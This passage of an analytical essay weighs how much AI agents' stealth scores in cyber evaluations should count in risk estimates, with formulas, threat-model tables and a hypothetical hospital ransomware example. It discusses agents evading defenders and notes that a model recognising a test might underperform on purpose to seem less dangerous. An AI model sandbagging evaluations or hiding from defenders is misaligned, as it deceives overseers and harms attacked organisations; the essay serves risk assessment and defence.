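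In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the number with an "action priority" of high, medium or low. Teams look this up in a table that gives the most weight to severity, less to occurrence and the least to detection. The life-threatening fault in Barsalou's example now gets a high priority and the trivial one a low priority. The change need not create more work. In Barsalou's simulation of 10,000 combinations of scores, acting on high and medium priorities required about as many improvements as acting on every number of 100 or more.

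In the table, the weight given to detection depends on severity and occurrence. When severity is 7 or 8 and occurrence is 1, the priority is low whatever the detection score. When severity is 9 or 10 and occurrence is 2 or 3, a detection score of 7 or more makes the priority high. The importance of stealth in a cyber attack similarly depends on the harm and the target.

But the handbook's ranking would be a poor guide to intrusions. A saboteur waiting in a power grid tries to hide, unlike a faulty weld, which a factory can catch before the car reaches a customer. His plan fails if the utility evicts him in time, so detection may deserve more weight than anything else.

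Multiplying the chances of success for each step of an attack can also count stealth twice. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack as series of steps. They sometimes left out the step of evading defences, or set its chance of success to 100%, because their estimates for other steps already accounted for evasion.

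### Finding the weight

The procedure below is an original proposal. It bases the weight on how sensitive the attack is to detection, then lowers the weight when the test fits the threat model badly.

1. Name the harm. A ransomware attack on a hospital may expose medical records and stop operations, and these harms happen at different times.
2. Find the time to objective, including any preparation on a supplier's network. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that a campaign stays slow if any part of it does, so an agent's fastest step is a poor guide.
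3. Estimate how long the target takes to notice an intruder, and how long it then takes to evict him.
4. Ask whether late detection still recovers anything. If the victim can cancel what the thief took, as with card numbers, the thief still benefits from stealth after the theft.
5. Ask whether re-entry is cheap, since that lowers the sensitivity. Lohn notes that a failed attempt costs an attacker little unless it reveals his methods or infrastructure.
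6. Check that the test measured the relevant kind of stealth.

The first five steps give the sensitivity, and the weight is then

sensitivity to detection × detection's share of the time to eviction × probability that the result carries over

The second factor is needed because a stealthier agent delays detection but not the response that follows. The third is the assessor's judgment of how likely the agent is to do as well against the real target as it did in the test.

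Suppose a developer wants to assess ransomware attacks on a group of hospitals. The attackers need 79 hours to copy the records and five days to encrypt the systems, which are typical times from the investigations described earlier. The hospitals take four days on average to notice an intrusion and one more to evict the attackers. The sensitivity is 0.66 for the theft and 1 for the encryption, because encryption takes as long as the mean time to eviction. Detection makes up 80% of the time to eviction, so the weights are 0.53 for the theft and 0.8 for the encryption before adjusting for the quality of the stealth test. If the only test lasted a few hours, the assessor might give its result a 50% chance of carrying over, which would reduce the weights to 0.26 and 0.4.

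If the test showed that defenders took twice as long to notice the new agent, and the same held at the hospitals, their mean time to eviction would rise from five days to nine. By the one-act formula, the encryption would then succeed 57% of the time instead of 37%. With a 50% chance that the result carries over, the best estimate is 47%. If the hospitals instead took one day to notice an intruder and four to evict it, the same result would raise the success rate only to 43%, even if it carried over.

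The hospitals' response time may be harder to estimate than the agent's stealth. If their mean time to eviction could be anywhere from two to 50 days, the sensitivity for the encryption could range from 2.5 down to 0.1. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible values as well as a best guess, which makes ranges this wide easy to see. Here the developer would learn more by asking the hospitals how fast they respond than by running another stealth test.

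### Checking what a test measured

Tests can define detection differently. Balassone and colleagues measure the time from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first alert, log entry or response. By that definition, the unread alert at the US federal agency would count as detection, so the detection time would be at most four days instead of 20. An assessor who used the four-day figure would greatly underestimate how long such an intruder can keep access.

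A test can also give a high score for something the attacker does not want. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, discuss studies of how convincingly AI models write scam emails. They cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a model that writes emails nobody would suspect is less useful to these scammers than its score implies.

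How much a stealth measurement should count also depends on when the test stops. AISI's Zero Energy runs ended before the agents stole any data, so they could not measure how soon after a theft anyone would notice, which a thief of card numbers needs to know.

### Weights by threat model

In the table below, a high weight means a sensitivity above 0.5 and a low weight means one below 0.1. The figures come from the earlier formulas and examples. They assume that the test fits the threat model and that a stealthier agent lengthens the whole time to eviction, so an assessor still has to apply the other two factors.

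| Threat model | What must stay hidden, and for how long | Type of harm | Measurement that bears on it | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing espionage | The spy's access, for as long as he wants new material | Grows every day | How long access lasts on a monitored network | High | 0.7 for a year of spying if eviction takes 176 days on average |
| One-time theft | The thief, until the copy is out | Mostly complete at once | Share of attacks that finish before eviction | Low to high | For a one-day theft, 0.01 if eviction takes 100 days and 2 if it takes 12 hours |
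| Pre-positioning | The access, until the chosen moment, perhaps years away | Little until the attack, then sudden | How often access survives months of waiting and return visits | High | If eviction takes 100 days, 3.65 for an attack exactly a year away and 0.8 for one at a random time |
| Ransomware | The intruder, for days, until he has copied and encrypted enough | Stolen data, then an outage | Share of attacks that finish before eviction, including the search for backups | Low to high | For a five-day attack, 0.05 if eviction takes 100 days and 2.5 if it takes two |
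| Mass exploitation | The flaw, until the attacker uses it; each theft, for minutes | Many thefts at once | Number of victims reached before a fix | Low | 0.01 for a ten-minute theft, even if eviction takes 12 hours |
| Open disruption | The preparation, for up to months; the attack itself, not at all | Immediate, and lasts until service returns | How soon a defender like the supplier notices the preparation | Low for the attack, up to high for the preparation | 0.7 for ten weeks inside a supplier that takes 100 days to evict intruders |
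| Undirected agents | The agent's activity, until it finishes its task | Varies, and continues until somebody stops the agent | How soon the operator notices and ends the run | High for hiding from a watchful operator, low for hiding from victims | The operator can stop every run at once |

None of the tests described earlier lasted for months, so they fit worst where stealth matters most. Suppose an assessor thinks a result from a six-hour test has a 5% chance of carrying over to a saboteur's year-long wait and a 50% chance for a ransomware attack on a well-monitored company. If detection takes up nearly all the time to eviction in both cases, the weights are about 0.18 for the saboteur and 1.25 for the ransomware attack. The test should therefore influence the ransomware estimate much more, even though the saboteur depends more on stealth.

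A threat can be serious even if stealth measurements get little weight in judging it. The saboteur may be very dangerous, but the six-hour test provides little evidence about him, so the assessor has to rely on other evidence, such as how long human intruders have kept similar access.

### A hypothetical model with three results

In a hypothetical evaluation, an AI agent has up to ten hours to copy a database from a simulated company network. It succeeds in 80% of runs without defenders. With defenders on the same network, it finishes before they evict it in 50% of runs, and in 20% of runs it finishes without them ever noticing it. The first two figures resemble those in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, which also compared the same networks with and without AI defenders.

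Out of 100 runs with defenders, the agent succeeds unnoticed in 20 and succeeds in another 30 after the defenders notice it but before they can evict it. It fails in the other 50. About 20 of those would probably have failed even without defenders, because the agent failed in 20% of the undefended runs.

The 80% figure applies to mass exploitation and other fast attacks on organisations where nobody will respond in time. It also applies to the final stage of open disruption, when the attacker no longer cares about being noticed.

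For a one-time theft from a monitored company, the relevant figure is 50%, which counts the 30 runs in which the defenders noticed the agent too late as successes for the thief. For ransomware, the same kind of figure should come from a longer test in which the agent also has to find the backups and encrypt the systems, so it would probably be lower than 50%.

For espionage and pre-positioning, the 20% is the figure to start from, because spies and saboteurs who are waiting to act do not want the victim to discover them on the first day. None of the three figures fits an agent that attacks without being told to, because the evaluators told the tested agent to attack, and the defenders were watching the company's network rather than the computers running the agent.

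Multiplying the three figures would give 8%, but that result doesn't apply to any threat model, because the 50% already accounts for the agent's failures of skill and the 20% is part of the 50%.

The first two figures also give an estimate of the sensitivity. The agent finishes 62.5% as often with defenders as without them. If the defenders evict intruders at a constant rate, the one-act formula gives a sensitivity of 0.47. An agent that made eviction take twice as long would succeed in 63% of runs. The original agent would succeed in 12% of runs against defenders who evicted intruders four times as fast. The 50% therefore applies to this agent against these defenders, and an assessor has to adjust it for faster or slower defenders.

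None of the figures measures access that lasts a year. One way to extrapolate is to assume that defenders notice the agent at a constant rate. A quarter of the runs that would otherwise succeed stay unnoticed, so if each run takes the full ten hours, the average time to detection is about seven hours. At that rate, the agent would have practically no chance of lasting a year. But this may overstate the chance of detection, because the agent was busy exploring and copying during the test, while a saboteur spends most of the year waiting.

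Suppose instead that after an unnoticed first day the intruder returns only once a month to check his access. If the defenders have a 1% chance of catching him on each visit, his chance of still having access after a year is 18%. If they have a 25% chance, it is 0.6%. Both yearly figures include the risk of being caught on the first day. The same test results fit both cases, because the evaluators never measured a return visit.

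### When people supply the tradecraft

One objection to giving stealth measurements any weight is that a skilled operator can make a careless agent hard to detect. A group like GTG-1002, which built its own framework around Claude, could add rules about what to avoid to that framework once and apply them to every target. According to Help Net Security, AISI believes that a person steering the agents could improve on its Zero Energy results, but AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

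This is a good reason to distrust a poor stealth score when the likely attacker is an intelligence service, but a weaker one when the attacker is a novice, who has no tradecraft to supply.

Supervision also takes time. In the earlier Zero Energy example, a 15.4-hour attack succeeded 53% of the time against a target that takes 24 hours on average to evict intruders. Suppose an operator checks 200 of the agent's actions at three minutes each. This adds ten hours to the attack, but the agent makes fewer mistakes and the mean time to eviction doubles. The attack now succeeds 59% of the time, which is only a small improvement. But for a spy who wants a year of access, ten hours is a negligible delay, and doubling the time to eviction helps a great deal.

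Evaluators could measure this by giving the same agent to experienced operators and to novices. Until they do, an agent's unguided score is best treated as the minimum that skilled attackers could achieve if they have time to supervise it.

### What a poor score proves

A model can score badly for reasons other than lack of skill. When Dawson and Wood first tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it took no action in 50 of 70 runs because a content filter blocked the request. They got usable results only after obtaining special access for security work. Claude Opus 5 refused the task every time, so they left it out of the ranking. An assessor who counted the blocked and refused runs as failures would have underestimated both models.

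Weak prompting is another possibility. Dawson and Wood's instructions never mentioned stealth, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that the software around a model in a benchmark is only one of many set-ups an attacker might use. But better instructions may help less than expected. Dawson and Wood say their benchmark was inspired by real mistakes that agents made even when users had explicitly told them not to. In one benchmark run, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly said it should be careful, but took this to mean saving its limited requests.

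A model that recognises a test might also be careless on purpose to seem less dangerous. Evaluators would struggle to detect this, because faked carelessness leaves the same traces as real carelessness. They can correct for weak prompts by telling the model to hide, but this can make the problem worse because it also reveals what they want to measure.

Evaluators can run the test with and without an instruction to hide. If the score rises sharply with the instruction, the original prompt was probably too weak. If the score stays low while the model does very well on other hacking tasks, they have some reason to suspect that it is deliberately underperforming, though it may just be bad at hiding.

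A good score is therefore stronger evidence than a poor one, and should usually be treated as more likely to carry over beyond the test. An agent that repeatedly avoids notice in a realistic test has shown that it can, but a careless agent might have done the same with a better prompt.

### One model, many attackers

Spies, thieves and saboteurs can all use the same model, but applying the highest weight in the table to every threat as a precaution would badly exaggerate the effect of stealth. Suppose a model would cause $500 million of expected harm a year through mass theft, with a sensitivity of 0.05, and $50 million through sabotage, with a sensitivity of 2. If greater stealth reduced the eviction rate by 10%, expected harm would rise by about $2.5 million from theft and $10 million from sabotage, or $12.5 million in all. Applying the sabotage sensitivity to both would give an increase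 of $110 million, almost nine times the correct figure.

It makes more sense to calculate each threat separately and add up the results. A developer may still refuse to trade the worst harms against ordinary financial losses. If the sabotage could kill people, the developer might require strong safeguards regardless of the total or how well the attacker hides. Car makers used to apply a similar rule based on severity, requiring attention to any failure rated 9 or 10.

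A shared model can also help defenders. If thousands of attackers use the same model and their attacks follow the same patterns, discovering one attack could make all of the attackers easier to catch.

Stealth can also affect how many attackers adopt a model, which the sensitivity leaves out. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that attackers are more likely to use an AI tool if it gets past existing defences at least as often as their current methods. A model that is much noisier than a human might therefore attract few careful attackers, even if it saves them money. Once the model is as quiet as a human, they may care more about cost and scale than about further improvements in stealth.

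### Weakly monitored targets

Many organisations would take weeks to notice an intruder, so stealth probably decides whether an attack succeeds for only a small share of victims. Those victims can still account for a large share of the harm, because large organisations are often both better defended and more valuable. In the ransomware survey described earlier, the median demand was about 40 times as large for the biggest organisations as for the smallest.

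Suppose attackers try the same five-day attack on 100 organisations. Ninety-five of them take an average of 100 days to evict an intruder and would each lose one unit of value if the attack succeeded. The other five take an average of two days and would each lose 40 units. If greater stealth doubles both averages, the expected number of victims rises about 4%, from 91 to 94, and the expected harm rises 40%, from 107 units to 150.

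The result depends on attackers choosing the five well-defended organisations as often as the others. If they avoided those five, stealth would matter much less. This objection applies more to criminals who will take any victim than to spies, who need a particular one.

Monitoring may also improve. Lohn expects that sufficiently reliable AI could give capable defenders to organisations that cannot afford them today. If many small firms began evicting intruders within days, more attacks would depend on stealth to succeed, and assessors would have to give stealth measurements more weight for theft and ransomware.

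### Release and safeguard decisions

A stealth result can change a decision only if the developer would decide differently at the two ends of the result's plausible range. Suppose a developer plans to limit a model's hacking abilities to vetted customers if a ransomware attack on the hospitals would succeed more than half the time. In the earlier example, the success rate was 37% with the old agent and 57% with one that took twice as long to notice, so a good test of stealth could decide the matter. If the hospitals took 100 days to evict intruders, the success rate would be above 95% with either agent, and the developer should restrict the model without waiting for the test.

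How much weight a stealth measurement deserves also depends on how the developer releases the model. As in the earlier espionage example, extra stealth against victims helps a spy little if his AI provider monitors its service well, and much more if nobody does. A stealth result might therefore be a good reason not to publish a model's weights, since the developer cannot monitor or withdraw copies that other people run, even if offering the same model as a monitored service would be acceptable.

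Different improvements in stealth also call for different safeguards, and a single stealth score could easily hide which kind of improvement a model has made. Suppose the hypothetical model has two possible successors. Defenders never notice the first in 40% of runs, up from 20%, but it still finishes before eviction in 50%. The second still goes unnoticed in 20% of runs, but finishes before eviction in 65%, up from 50%. The first is a greater concern for espionage, and the developer might respond by looking for customers who return to the same network for months. The second is a greater concern for theft and ransomware, where warning victims within hours would be more useful.

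A stealth score alone should neither clear a model for release nor block it. An agent with a poor score can still harm many weakly monitored organisations if it succeeds in 80% of undefended runs, and an agent with a high score may be unable to break in. The developer needs to know how often an agent both succeeds and stays hidden in the same run.

Defenders may have good reason to act even without stealth measurements. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre was cautious about what Zero Energy shows, but he still said that the progress of AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", according to Help Net Security. An organisation with no one to respond to alerts resembles the range on which the agents succeeded.

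AISI also changed its safeguards without a measurement of how well agents can hide. After the July 2026 incident in its own test, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening security and reviewing its test design. The lack of monitoring was enough to justify the changes, whether or not the agents were good at hiding.
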